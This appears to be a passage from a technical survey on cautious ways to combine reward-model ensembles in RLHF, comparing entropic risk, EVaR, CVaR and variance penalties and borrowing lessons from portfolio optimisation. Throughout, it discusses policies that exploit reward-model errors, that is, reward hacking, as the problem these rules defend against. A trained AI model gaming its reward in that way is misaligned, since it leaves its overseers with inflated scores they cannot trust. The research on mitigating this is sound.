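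Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the adversary's strength empirically. Their adversary reweights data points, not reward models, but the general method also applies to reward models. They solve the problem at several strengths and use resampled data to estimate the mean and variance of the outcome at each. In a portfolio example, one setting cut the estimated variance by 42 per cent and lowered expected utility by only 0.07 per cent. Choosing the strength by the mean alone would have meant no caution, and the usual confidence levels of 90 to 99 per cent led to very conservative portfolios. For reward models, the outcome to measure would be response quality as judged by people.

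### Entropic value at risk

The entropic score is monotone and satisfies the condition on blends. It is not positively homogeneous, so *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists it as not coherent. If β stays at 1 while all the scores in the running example are divided by ten, the entropic scores are 0.1 for Safe, 0.165 for Upside and 0.141 for Downside. Downside now ranks above Safe, although only the units have changed.

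Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, add that the parameter is hard to interpret and hard to relate to a quantile or a CVaR. They prefer entropic value at risk, or EVaR, a coherent measure that Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011. Here the adversary has a fixed budget instead of paying a price. Any distribution Q is free as long as its KL divergence from p is at most log(1/α), and nothing beyond that is allowed:

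EVaR_α = the minimum of E_Q[r] over all Q with KL(Q‖p) ≤ log(1/α).

An equivalent formula uses the entropic score:

EVaR_α = the highest value, over all β > 0, of S_β − β log(1/α).

The designer chooses α, and the formula optimizes β separately for each response. If the rewards double, the best β doubles too, which is why EVaR is homogeneous.

The second formula also explains the name. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, describe EVaR as the tightest bound on value at risk that follows from Chernoff's inequality. For rewards, the inequality bounds the chance of a reward at or below z by exp(z/β) E[exp(−r/β)], for any β. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for z gives S_β − β log(1/α). Each β therefore gives a level that the reward falls below with probability at most α, and EVaR is the highest of these levels.

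EVaR is at least as cautious as CVaR at the same α. CVaR allows any weights up to 1/(αK), and for such weights log(Kwᵢ) is never more than log(1/α), so their KL divergence is within the budget. The EVaR adversary can use all of these weights and others besides. The gap is large for Downside:

| α | Quantile | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −2 | −5.65 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −2.77 |

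All three rules give Upside a value of 1 at these levels. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, cite as an advantage of EVaR that it is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, while CVaR is not. This property doesn't raise Upside's value, because nine of its ten scores tie for lowest and the adversary can put no weight on the tenth at any α up to 0.9.

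For a normal reward, EVaR is the standard-deviation penalty m − s√(2 log(1/α)). At α = 0.1 the multiple of s is about 2.15, compared with 1.755 for CVaR. So penalizing the adversary's changes to the distribution leads to the variance penalty, while limiting them leads to the standard-deviation penalty. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) finds the same advantage for a wider family of limits, where the robust score approximates a penalty on spread but, unlike the plain penalty, is coherent and leads to a convex problem.

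*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses a version of EVaR to guard against poor performance on some kinds of text. An adversary can reweight spans of the training text within a KL budget. At each step, the method solves for the best tilt parameter and then trains hardest on the spans with the highest loss. It does not address disagreement between reward models.

Outside RLHF, entropic risk is attractive mainly because it makes computation easier. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces its use in sequential decision problems to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, and explains that it is the only risk measure that satisfies a recursion like the Bellman equation, which builds the value of a plan from the values of its later steps. Su and colleagues show that EVaR keeps most of this benefit. However, the recursion handles chance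 that resolves step by step, which uncertainty about the reward function does not, and scoring a single finished response needs no recursion.

### Heavy tails

The entropic score is minus infinity when E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite, which happens for some reward distributions. Suppose a response's reward has mean 2 and follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. Its variance is 5/3, so the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 gives a score of about 1.17, and CVaR at α = 0.1 gives about −0.30. The entropic score is minus infinity for every β, and so is EVaR for every α below 1. The variance penalty therefore does not approximate the entropic score for this distribution, however small λ is.

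The reason is that the adversary can lower the expected reward without limit, with almost no KL penalty, when the reward has a heavy lower tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that moving a tiny probability to an enormous value can raise the mean of such a distribution as far as one likes, with almost no KL divergence from the original. They study a policy that exploits errors in the reward despite a KL penalty, but the same argument applies to the adversary with the signs reversed.

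Whether the entropic score is finite depends only on the lower tail of the reward. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler use the log-normal distribution to show that EVaR can exist when just one tail is heavy. A log-normal reward has a heavy upper tail but still gets a finite entropic score, while the negative of a log-normal reward gets minus infinity. In the middle case, where the chance of a reward below −x shrinks like exp(−x/b), the score is finite only when β is larger than b.

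The evidence on learned rewards is somewhat reassuring but indirect. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on up to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one set of scores for random tokens was ambiguous. But each distribution shows how one reward model scores many responses, while the entropic score depends on how many plausible reward models would score one response, and the two distributions need not have similar tails.

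An ensemble can hide the problem, because an average of ten exponentials is always finite. Moving all the weight to the lowest-scoring model incurs a penalty of β log K, so the entropic score is at most β log K above the lowest score. With a heavy lower tail, a larger ensemble tends to contain a much lower minimum, so the score keeps falling as the designer adds models. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR or another quantile-based rule for such cases.

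### The opposite sign

Hahami and colleagues also derive a second formula, which differs only in sign:

S⁺_β = β log E[exp(r/β)].

This score is never below the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. It comes from treating the choice of a response as Bayesian inference. Rewards are shifted so that the highest is 0, and a response with reward r is assumed to be optimal with probability exp(r/β). When the reward is uncertain, averaging over it makes this probability E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the response's probability under the reference policy. The result has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, with S⁺_β as the reward. In this derivation β has to be the KL coefficient, whereas in the pessimistic score it can be set separately.

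In the running example at β = 1, the optimistic scores are 1 for Safe, 8.70 for Upside and 2.89 for Downside. Relative to the reference policy, the trained policy would favour Upside over Safe by a factor of about 2,200, based on the estimate of one model in ten.

The problem is that the calculation conditions on success. If Upside is optimal, the model that gives it a reward of 11 is probably right, so the calculation raises that model's probability from 10 per cent to 99.96 per cent without any new evidence about the reward. Hahami and colleagues accept the formula as the correct Bayesian answer under its assumptions when robustness is not a concern. They don't use it because a policy that seeks out responses overrated by a single model would encourage the reward hacking they want to prevent.

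Optimism can still be useful when the reward is not in doubt. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses this sign to encourage exploration when training language models on tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 1, a small gain in the success rate counts about 2.7 times as much on a problem the model almost always fails as on one it almost always solves. The randomness in these tasks comes from the policy's sampling, so a rare high reward is a success worth repeating.

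## How sensitive each rule is to estimation error

The ten scores in the running example are a small sample, although the example treats them as the exact distribution of rewards. Ten models with different random seeds would give different scores. Investors have the same difficulty because they estimate means and variances from past returns, and they have decades of experience with optimising scores that contain estimation errors.

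### Errors in the means

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, made the standard criticism, which is that mean-variance optimisation tends to magnify the errors in its inputs. For example, take two funds with the same expected return, a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year and a correlation of 0.95. An investor with correct estimates splits the money equally. If the investor overestimates one fund's return by d, the best share for that fund becomes

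1/2 + d/(4λσ²(1 − ρ)),

where σ is the standard deviation and ρ the correlation. At λ = 2, an error of one percentage point raises the share from 50 to 112.5 per cent, and the investor sells the other fund short to pay for it.

Michaud warned that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than dividing the money equally, though he still preferred optimisation to many ad hoc methods. *1/N* later compared fourteen portfolio models with equal division on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better.

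Errors in the means do the most harm. In 1993 Chopra and Ziemba varied the inputs for ten Dow Jones stocks, using monthly returns from 1980 to 1989. A paper in the *MME 2015 proceedings* reports their finding that an error in a mean did more than ten times as much damage as one in a variance, and more than twenty times as much as one in a covariance. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) explains that many researchers therefore study the portfolio with the lowest variance, which requires no estimate of the means. Designers of reward models can't do the same, because a rule that ignores the mean reward can't separate good responses from bad ones.

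Best-of-n sampling also magnifies errors in the mean, because it favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds this effect. Let e be the standard deviation of the error in the ensemble mean, and suppose the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any error shared by every response to the prompt, the chosen response's score then exceeds its true reward by at most e√(2 log n) on average, or 4.3e for the 12,500 responses per prompt that Coste and colleagues drew. If all the responses were equally good and the errors were independent and normal, the average excess would be about 3.9e, so the bound is fairly tight.

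Averaging more models reduces e only if their errors differ. With K models whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error in the mean has variance

σ²[1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K].

If each model's estimate has variance σ² and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ² for five models and 0.55σ² for ten, and it never falls below 0.5σ² however many models are added. Averaging just two independent models gives 0.5σ², a lower variance than averaging ten of these correlated ones.

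*Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024) argues that regularisation and robust optimisation readily deal with the sensitivity of mean-variance portfolios to estimation error. Regularisation discourages extreme holdings, much as the KL penalty discourages extreme policies. Robust optimisation optimises for the least favourable inputs within a plausible range, much as the worst-case rule does. For learned rewards, that range is hard to estimate, because an ensemble whose members share errors makes it look narrower than it is.

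### CVaR with fifty months of data

Replacing the variance with a coherent measure can make estimation errors worse. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated an investor who chooses among five stock indices after seeing 50, 200 or 400 months of returns. They used three artificial markets. In the first, returns are normal, with means and covariances taken from 299 months of real data. The other two add a 5 per cent chance each month that all five indices suffer a large loss together. The size of this loss has an exponential tail in one and a heavier power-law tail in the other.

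For each simulated history, Lim and colleagues compared portfolios with the same expected return and found the one with the lowest estimated variance and the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. They had designed the markets, so they could then calculate each portfolio's true CVaR. They repeated this 50 times. The table gives the range of true CVaRs at an expected return of 40 basis points (0.4 per cent) a month. The figures are losses in basis points, so lower is better.

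| Market | Months of data | Variance-optimised | CVaR-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 613–691 | 621–942 |
| Normal | 400 | 612–620 | 612–709 |
| Exponential tail | 50 | 2,721–2,992 | 2,736–10,610 |
| Exponential tail | 400 | 2,720–2,745 | 2,728–3,388 |
| Power tail | 50 | 1,110–1,242 | 1,123–1,778 |
| Power tail | 400 | 1,110–1,179 | 1,112–1,299 |

The investor who wanted a low CVaR would have done better to minimise the variance. In the normal market, the two methods would choose the same portfolio if the investor knew the true distribution, so the whole difference comes from estimation error. The CVaR here covers the worst 1 per cent of months. With 50 months of data, its estimate depends only on the worst month, while the variance estimate uses all 50.

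The CVaR investor would also have greatly underestimated the risk. In the normal market with 50 months of data, the optimised portfolios had estimated CVaRs of 171 to 588, all below the lowest true value of 621. Minimising estimated risk favours portfolios whose estimates happen to be too low. *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* shows the same effect for variance.

CVaR does catch up in one case. When the investor sought the lowest risk without a target return, the results in the power-tail market were as follows:

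| Months of data | Variance-optimised | CVaR-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 990–2,151 | 1,043–2,758 |
| 200 | 974–1,764 | 1,007–1,403 |
| 400 | 980–1,580 | 988–1,177 |

This is probably because losses in this market have an infinite fourth moment, which makes the estimated variance erratic. Lim and colleagues still regard 50 months as the realistic case because investors rarely use data more than five years old.

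All the comparisons at a fixed return assume that the investor knows the true means. When the investor had to estimate them from 50 months of normally distributed data, the true CVaRs ranged from 470 to 2,210 for variance-optimised portfolios and from 490 to 2,150 for CVaR-optimised ones. The true returns also missed the target. The choice of risk measure then hardly mattered, which fits what Chopra and Ziemba found.

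*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2011) gives a similar example with ten stocks and 250 days of normally distributed returns. The estimate of 5 per cent CVaR depends on only the worst 12.5 days. Among the optimised portfolios with a daily return of 0.1 per cent, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3 to 4 per cent.

They suggest two remedies. For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and Student's t, CVaR is a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation, so the investor can solve the variance problem instead. For other distributions, they suggest excluding portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR is too variable. A designer whose scores are roughly normal could likewise replace CVaR with the matching standard-deviation penalty.

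### When one option wins in every case

In *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) found that sometimes no portfolio is optimal under any coherent measure. Suppose an investor has seen two assets for two months, and the second asset earned more in both. If short selling is allowed, selling the first asset to buy more of the second improves the return in both months. A larger trade always looks better, so there is no best portfolio.

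The general proof uses all four axioms. Let portfolio u earn at least d more than portfolio v in every period of the sample, with d above zero. By monotonicity and translation invariance, the score of the difference, S(u − v), is at least d. Now take any portfolio w and add a units of this difference. Superadditivity and homogeneity give

S(w + a(u − v)) ≥ S(w) + aS(u − v) ≥ S(w) + ad,

which grows without limit as a increases.

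Kondor and Varga-Haszonits state the theorem more broadly, for any u that is never worse than v and is better at least once. That version needs a further condition, because the score of u minus v can then be zero. For example, Upside minus Safe is 0 under nine models and 10 under the tenth, so its worst-case score is 0. This matters little with continuous returns, where exact ties almost never happen.

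If short selling is allowed, the worst-case rule has no optimum when an asset or portfolio happens to beat another in every period of the sample. For elliptical returns, the probability that an optimum exists has an exact formula. With five assets and ten periods, about a quarter of samples have no optimum, and with fifty periods almost none do. The variance has an optimum whenever there are more periods than assets. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that banning short selling only hides the instability, because the investor puts as much money as the rules allow into the apparent winner, which may be different in another sample.

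The runaway solution has no direct counterpart in RLHF, because a policy cannot give a response a negative probability. But a similar problem arises when every reward model overrates the same response, though this analogy goes beyond what Kondor and Varga-Haszonits prove. If every model overrates a response by 10 points, its lowest model score is also 10 points too high, and a monotone rule that values a certain reward at face value can never score the response below that. A variance penalty does not correct the error either, because adding 10 to every score leaves the variance unchanged. The response's scores under the variance penalty, CVaR, the worst-case rule and the entropic rule therefore all rise by exactly 10, so this problem gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

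*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no other calculation on the scores would help. Each score is the true quality plus that model's error, so adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. One therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether a response is good or all the models overrate it.

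Finding an error shared by all the models takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or an automatic check of the answer. But random noise in a single outside judge looks exactly like a shared error. The paper therefore proposes calculating the models' apparent errors relative to each of two outside judges with independent errors, then taking the covariance between the two sets. The judges' own noise cancels in this covariance.

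Independent errors can also produce a false winner if the search covers enough responses. Suppose 12,500 responses all have the same true reward as Safe, and each model is equally likely to score each response too high or too low, independently of the other models. About 1,560 responses will then beat Safe under all of three models, 390 under all of five and 12 under all of ten. This weakens the earlier case for choosing Upside over Safe, unless the ten models cover all the possibilities.

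### Ensembles of three to ten

Reward-model ensembles usually have three to ten members, according to Hahami and colleagues. At that size, CVaR is often just the lowest score, so it has the same weakness as the estimate Lim and colleagues made from 50 months of data.

The table assumes that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| Members | Average lowest score, relative to the true mean | Standard deviation of the lowest score | Relative error of the estimated variance |
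|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85σ | 0.75σ | 100% |
| 5 | −1.16σ | 0.67σ | 71% |
| 10 | −1.54σ | 0.59σ | 47% |

The number of models is therefore a hidden parameter of the worst-case rule. Increasing the number from three to ten makes the rule almost twice as cautious, even if the uncertainty is the same and the designer changes no other setting. When two worst-case ensembles of different sizes are compared, the results reflect differences in caution as well as in the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

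With a fixed α, CVaR converges as the ensemble grows. At α = 0.2, its average is −0.85σ with three members, −1.16σ with five and −1.27σ with ten, and it approaches −1.40σ in a very large ensemble. Small ensembles therefore understate the tail risk even before any optimisation.

For roughly normal scores, applying a standard-deviation penalty gives a slightly steadier result than taking the lowest score, when both rules are equally cautious on average. With five members, the penalized score has a standard deviation of about 0.61σ, compared with 0.67σ for the lowest score. With ten members, the figures are 0.48σ and 0.59σ. These gains are much smaller than those in the portfolio study, which estimated the variance from 50 observations.

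The variance estimate is very noisy too. Hahami and colleagues give its relative error as √(2/(K − 1)), or 71 per cent for five members, as in the table. A long search will find responses whose scores agree by luck. With five independent normal scores, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance about 1.8 per cent of the time. Among 12,500 responses, about 220 would therefore receive almost no penalty. With ten members, about five would.

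The finding from finance that errors in means matter most holds for the variance penalty only when σ is small. With five members and λ = 0.5, the sampling error is 0.45σ in the mean and about 0.35σ² in the penalty, so the penalty's error is larger when σ exceeds about 1.3. Shared errors would add to the error in the mean and raise that threshold. Without them, the errors in the mean and the penalty are 0.22 and 0.09 points if σ is 0.5, and 1.34 and 3.18 points if σ is 3. The standard-deviation penalty with k = 1 adds an error of only about 0.34σ, which is always smaller than the error in the mean.

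Small samples also distort the entropic score. Hahami and colleagues point out that its direct estimate is too high on average, and that this bias grows with σ/β. With σ = 3 and β = 1, the true score for a normal reward is 4.5 points below the mean. But the estimate is never below the lowest score in the ensemble, so with five members it averages at most 3.5 points below the mean. The truncated formula, m − v/(2β), is correct on average for normal rewards if v is computed with the divisor K − 1, but its penalty then has the error of 3.18 points calculated above.

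A faulty model affects each rule differently. Suppose four of five models score a response at 0 and the fifth wrongly scores it at either 10 or −10.

| Rule | Fifth model gives −10 | Fifth model gives 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | 2 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −10 | −6 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Quantile, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | −5 | 0 |
| Worst case | −10 | 0 |
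| Entropic, β = 1 | −8.39 | 0.22 |

Only the quantile is unaffected by both errors. The worst-case rule, CVaR and the entropic score protect well against a model that overrates the response but poorly against one that underrates it. This asymmetry may suit an optimiser, because optimisation pushes the policy towards bad responses that a model overrates, while a policy that misses an underrated good response can usually find another.

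### Setting the parameters

The four main parameters differ in how easily a designer can set them. The last column assumes an ensemble of five.

| Parameter | Units | If every score doubles | Main difficulty with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/points | halve it | the estimated variance has an error of 71% |
| k | none | keep it | the estimated standard deviation has an error of 36% |
| α | none | keep it | every value up to 0.2 gives the lowest score |
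| β | points | double it | a small β makes the lowest score dominate |

Choosing β for the truncated entropic score amounts to choosing λ, and a value of λ that suits the early responses can be far too strong later in training. If the policy moves to responses on which the models' standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 grows from 0.5 to 4.5 points, while the standard-deviation penalty at k = 1 grows from 1 to 3. The variance penalty's faster growth may be useful if disagreement signals exploitation.

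The units of the variance have also caused trouble in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the risk comes from chance. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, propose replacing the variance with Gini's mean difference, which they call the Gini deviation. The two measures differ only in whether they square the gap between two independent draws:

Gini deviation = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|

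variance = ½ E[(X₁ − X₂)²].

Like the standard deviation, the Gini deviation scales in proportion to the rewards, so changing the units of the rewards does not change which policy is best.

Luo and colleagues tested variance penalties in a maze where the agent loses one point per step. The short route to the goal crosses a square that gives −15, −1 or 13 points at random, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids the square, so its return has no variance. With a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, a standard variance-based method learned the safe route well. Raising the reward to 40 made all three methods that penalise the variance of the total return perform worse, even though the safe route still had no variance. These methods estimate gradients from squared returns, and larger returns make those estimates noisier. Dividing all the rewards by a constant would reduce the noise,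 but it would also change the trade-off between mean and variance.

A fourth method penalised the variance of the reward at each step instead. It found the safe route when the goal was worth 20 points but failed when the goal was worth 40. Its training reward includes −λ times the squared reward, so at λ = 0.1 a goal worth 20 points brings a deduction of 40. This can turn reaching the goal into a punishment, even though doing so involves no risk.

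In a simulated moon landing, success earned 100 points and landing on the right half of the ground added random noise to the reward. None of the four variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini method got about as much reward as a method that ignores risk, and it landed on the left more often. Its main drawback is that each update requires several complete runs.

A designer with five models' scores for a finished response can calculate the variance directly, which largely removes the problem of noisy squared returns. The variance is still in squared units, but the Gini deviation is in the same units as the scores. For an ensemble, the mean minus the Gini deviation is the average of the lower of two scores drawn at random with replacement. With five models, this gives weights of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent, from the lowest score to the highest.

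Since all the weights are positive, the rule is monotone, and one faulty model has a limited effect. In the example with the faulty fifth model, it would give −3.6 and 0.4. Its drawbacks are that it ties Upside and Downside and is only mildly cautious. In a large ensemble of normal scores, it is as cautious as a standard-deviation penalty with k of about 0.56.

### Training on the worst runs

CVaR has another drawback when the worst share consists of whole runs of a policy. The usual policy-gradient method samples N runs and learns only from the αN with the lowest returns. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) points out that this wastes a share 1 − α of the data. With 20 runs per update and α = 0.1, as in the paper's maze experiment, the policy learns from only two runs. It also learns nothing from its best runs, a problem that earlier researchers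 named "blindness to success".

The standard CVaR policy gradient weights each of the worst runs by how far its return falls below the estimated quantile. If those runs all have the same return, the differences are zero and the policy doesn't change. The method failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze, where many early runs end equally badly.

Luo and Delage add a second term that raises the quantiles below α. The goal stays the same, because CVaR is the average of those quantiles. But a quantile can be learned step by step from all the runs, much like an ordinary value function. In the maze, the combined method quickly learned the safe route. In the moon landing, it was the only method tested that landed on the safe side almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR at α = 0.2. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

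This waste is much smaller when CVaR summarises several reward models' scores for one response. Every sampled response, including the good ones, still contributes to training, because the rule discards only the higher scores each response receives.

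## Scoring each response or scoring the whole policy

The same cautious rule can lead to different behaviour depending on whether it scores each response or the whole policy. A designer can apply the rule to each response, as most of the examples so far have done, or calculate the policy's expected reward under each reward model and apply the rule to those values. Both methods give the same result when the rule is the mean, but they can differ for cautious rules because a policy can hedge by giving probability to several responses.

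### Hedging between reward functions

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be the true one, and a prompt has three possible responses.

| Option | First reward function | Second reward function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule picks C when it scores each response separately. But the even mix of A and B has an expected reward of 1 under both reward functions, so it beats C whichever is true. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also picks C when scoring responses separately, giving it 0.8 and A and B 0.5 each. It gives the mix 1 because the mix's expected reward is the same under both reward functions.

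Response-level scoring uses the second reward function for A and the first for B, although only one of them can be true. Policy-level scoring uses the same reward function for every response. Every coherent rule, the entropic score and both penalties satisfy the condition on blends, and under any rule that satisfies it, the policy's score is at least the average of its responses' scores. The response-level score is therefore a conservative estimate of the policy's score. The gap is largest when the reward models disagree in opposite directions about different responses, as with A and B. If the same model gives every response its lowest score, the two scores are equal under the worst-case rule, because mixing responses provides no hedge.

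A KL penalty makes the policy mix responses anyway. When a coherent rule scores the whole policy, the best policy is the one that ordinary training would produce if the reward were a single weighted average of the reward models, with the same weights for every response. In the example the weights are one half each, so A, B and C get rewards of 1, 1 and 0.8. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the trained policy gives A and B about 47 per cent of the time each and C 6 per cent. If each response is scored separately, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.8, and the trained policy gives C more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

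Plain averaging would produce the same policy here, but only because the example is symmetric. If B scored 1.5 under the second reward function instead of 2, averaging would favour A. In that case, the policy-level worst-case rule without a KL penalty would choose A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.86.

These guarantees hold only on average. Whichever reward function is true, half the people who get a response from the even mix get one worth 0. The mix replaces uncertainty about the reward function with randomness in the policy's sampling, which averages out over many prompts. It suits a tool that writes thousands of summaries, but C is better where a single worthless answer does lasting harm.

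Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse both routes for linear reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Let φ be the vector of features of a prompt and response, ν a reference vector, and ‖·‖ a norm that is large in directions the comparisons covered poorly. The two penalties are

policy level: β ‖E[φ] − ν‖

response level: β E[‖φ − ν‖],

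where the expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never larger than the second. In the example, the scores of A and B each have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of their standard deviations is 1, while the standard deviation of the mix is 0.

The policy-level penalty also has a stronger guarantee. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true reward minus its KL penalty falls short of any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's uncertainty penalty. If ν is the average feature vector of the reference policy, the reference policy's uncertainty penalty is zero, so the learned policy does at least as well as the reference policy by this measure, however poor the data. The response-level version lacks this guarantee because individual responses differ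 from the average even under the reference policy, but it works with standard training software.

### Rewards need a baseline

Each reward model's zero is arbitrary, so all its scores include an arbitrary constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, and that the minimum and median scores across models are meaningless if the models have different constants.

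Suppose one model scores three responses 1, 3 and 4, and another scores them 6, 8 and 9. The models agree on every preference and on its strength, but the variance of each response's score is 6.25. On its own this does no harm to the ranking, because a variance penalty subtracts the same amount from all three responses. The trouble starts when the models also disagree about the responses. If model i's score for a response is uᵢ + cᵢ, where cᵢ is its constant for the prompt, the variance across models is

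Var(u) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(u, c).

The covariance differs between responses, so arbitrary constants can change how the responses rank. Even when the covariance is zero, the constants shrink the differences between standard-deviation penalties. For example, if the genuine disagreement about two responses has standard deviations of 0 and 1, adding constants with a standard deviation of 3 raises these to 3 and 3.16. At k = 1, the difference between the penalties falls from 1 to 0.16.

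Even with policy-level scoring, the worst-case rule's choice can change when a constant is added to one reward function. Adding 2 to every score from the first reward function gives A scores of 4 and 0, B scores of 2 and 2, and C scores of 2.8 and 0.8. The rule now chooses B at either level and no longer hedges, although each reward function's ranking of responses and policies is unchanged.

*Helping or Herding?* centres the scores during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the sum of a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Subtracting each model's own score for a baseline, such as a reference response or the average response of the reference policy, cancels the constant exactly and leaves only the variance of the score differences.

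The choice of baseline affects the result. With A as the baseline, A scores 0 and 0, B scores −2 and 2, and C scores −1.2 and 0.8. The worst-case rule now chooses A, and mixing doesn't help, because any move away from A scores below 0 under the first reward function. A cautious rule keeps the baseline as a safe default unless another option scores higher under every reward function.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect for robots. A designer writes a reward function for a training environment, and the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. Any reward function that would have led to similar behaviour in training remains plausible. In a simulated grid, the designer rewards reaching a target and prefers dirt to grass, but the training grid has no lava. The robot therefore can't tell whether lava is good or bad, and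 it plans for the worst of several sampled reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines: the robot's starting state, the average features it encountered in training, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test grids. They expect the best choice to vary between situations.

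For a language model, the reference policy is a natural baseline because people have usually seen how it behaves. If it behaves badly, however, it is a poor baseline, because a cautious rule will tend to preserve the bad behaviour.

### Optimising a policy's return across reward functions

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* applies CVaR to the whole policy. In imitation learning, a system infers a reward function from demonstrations, but the demonstrations usually fit many reward functions. The paper's method, BROIL, calculates the policy's expected return ρᵢ under each of N sampled reward functions. It then maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of these returns, with weight w on CVaR.

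In a small environment with known dynamics, this is a linear programme. The trick is to describe a policy by u(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each return is then a weighted sum, ρᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a). The programme chooses u, the CVaR threshold η and a shortfall dᵢ for each reward function to

maximize (1 − w)(ρ₁ + … + ρ_N)/N + w[η − (d₁ + … + d_N)/(αN)]

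subject to dᵢ ≥ η − ρᵢ, dᵢ ≥ 0, u(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′).

The last condition requires that visits to a state come either from starting there, with probability p₀(s), or from moving there, with later steps discounted by γ. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in that state. Problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop. Replacing CVaR with a quantile would make the problem NP-hard, so no known method would solve every large case efficiently.

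One test uses a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but may be very expensive, especially for an old machine. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the risk-neutral policy never replaces parts. The policy for w = 1 always replaces them in the oldest state and randomizes in the two states before it, which is a hedge like the mix of A and B. Intermediate values of w improve CVaR greatly while lowering expected return only a little.

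BROIL can also subtract the demonstrator's return under each reward function before applying CVaR. In a second test, this baseline changes the chosen route, though both routes are reasonable. The demonstrator crosses a grid on white cells and avoids red ones, but never visits one corner from which the shortest way out is through red. At w = 1 and α = 0.05, the version with the baseline avoids red entirely, because the demonstrator never entered a red cell and any penalty for doing so counts as a loss relative to the demonstrator. The version without the baseline takes a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells may be penalized too and a long detour crosses many of them.

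Linear programming doesn't scale to continuous movements or unknown dynamics. Javed and colleagues therefore derived a policy-gradient version, PG-BROIL. At each update it collects some runs of the current policy and scores all of them with all N reward functions, which takes more computation but no extra trials. The average scores estimate ρ₁, …, ρ_N, and their α-quantile serves as the threshold η. The update then reinforces actions according to the weight

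(1/N) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × [(1 − w) + (w/α) × 1(ρᵢ ≤ η)],

where Aᵢ measures how much better than expected the action was under reward function i, and 1(ρᵢ ≤ η) is 1 for reward functions under which the whole policy does badly and 0 for the rest. If a policy in the earlier example gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, its expected rewards are 1.2 and 0.8. The second reward function is now the worst case, so with w = 1 and α = 0.5 the next update reinforces B. A fixed score for each response cannot do this, because it takes no account of what else the policy does.

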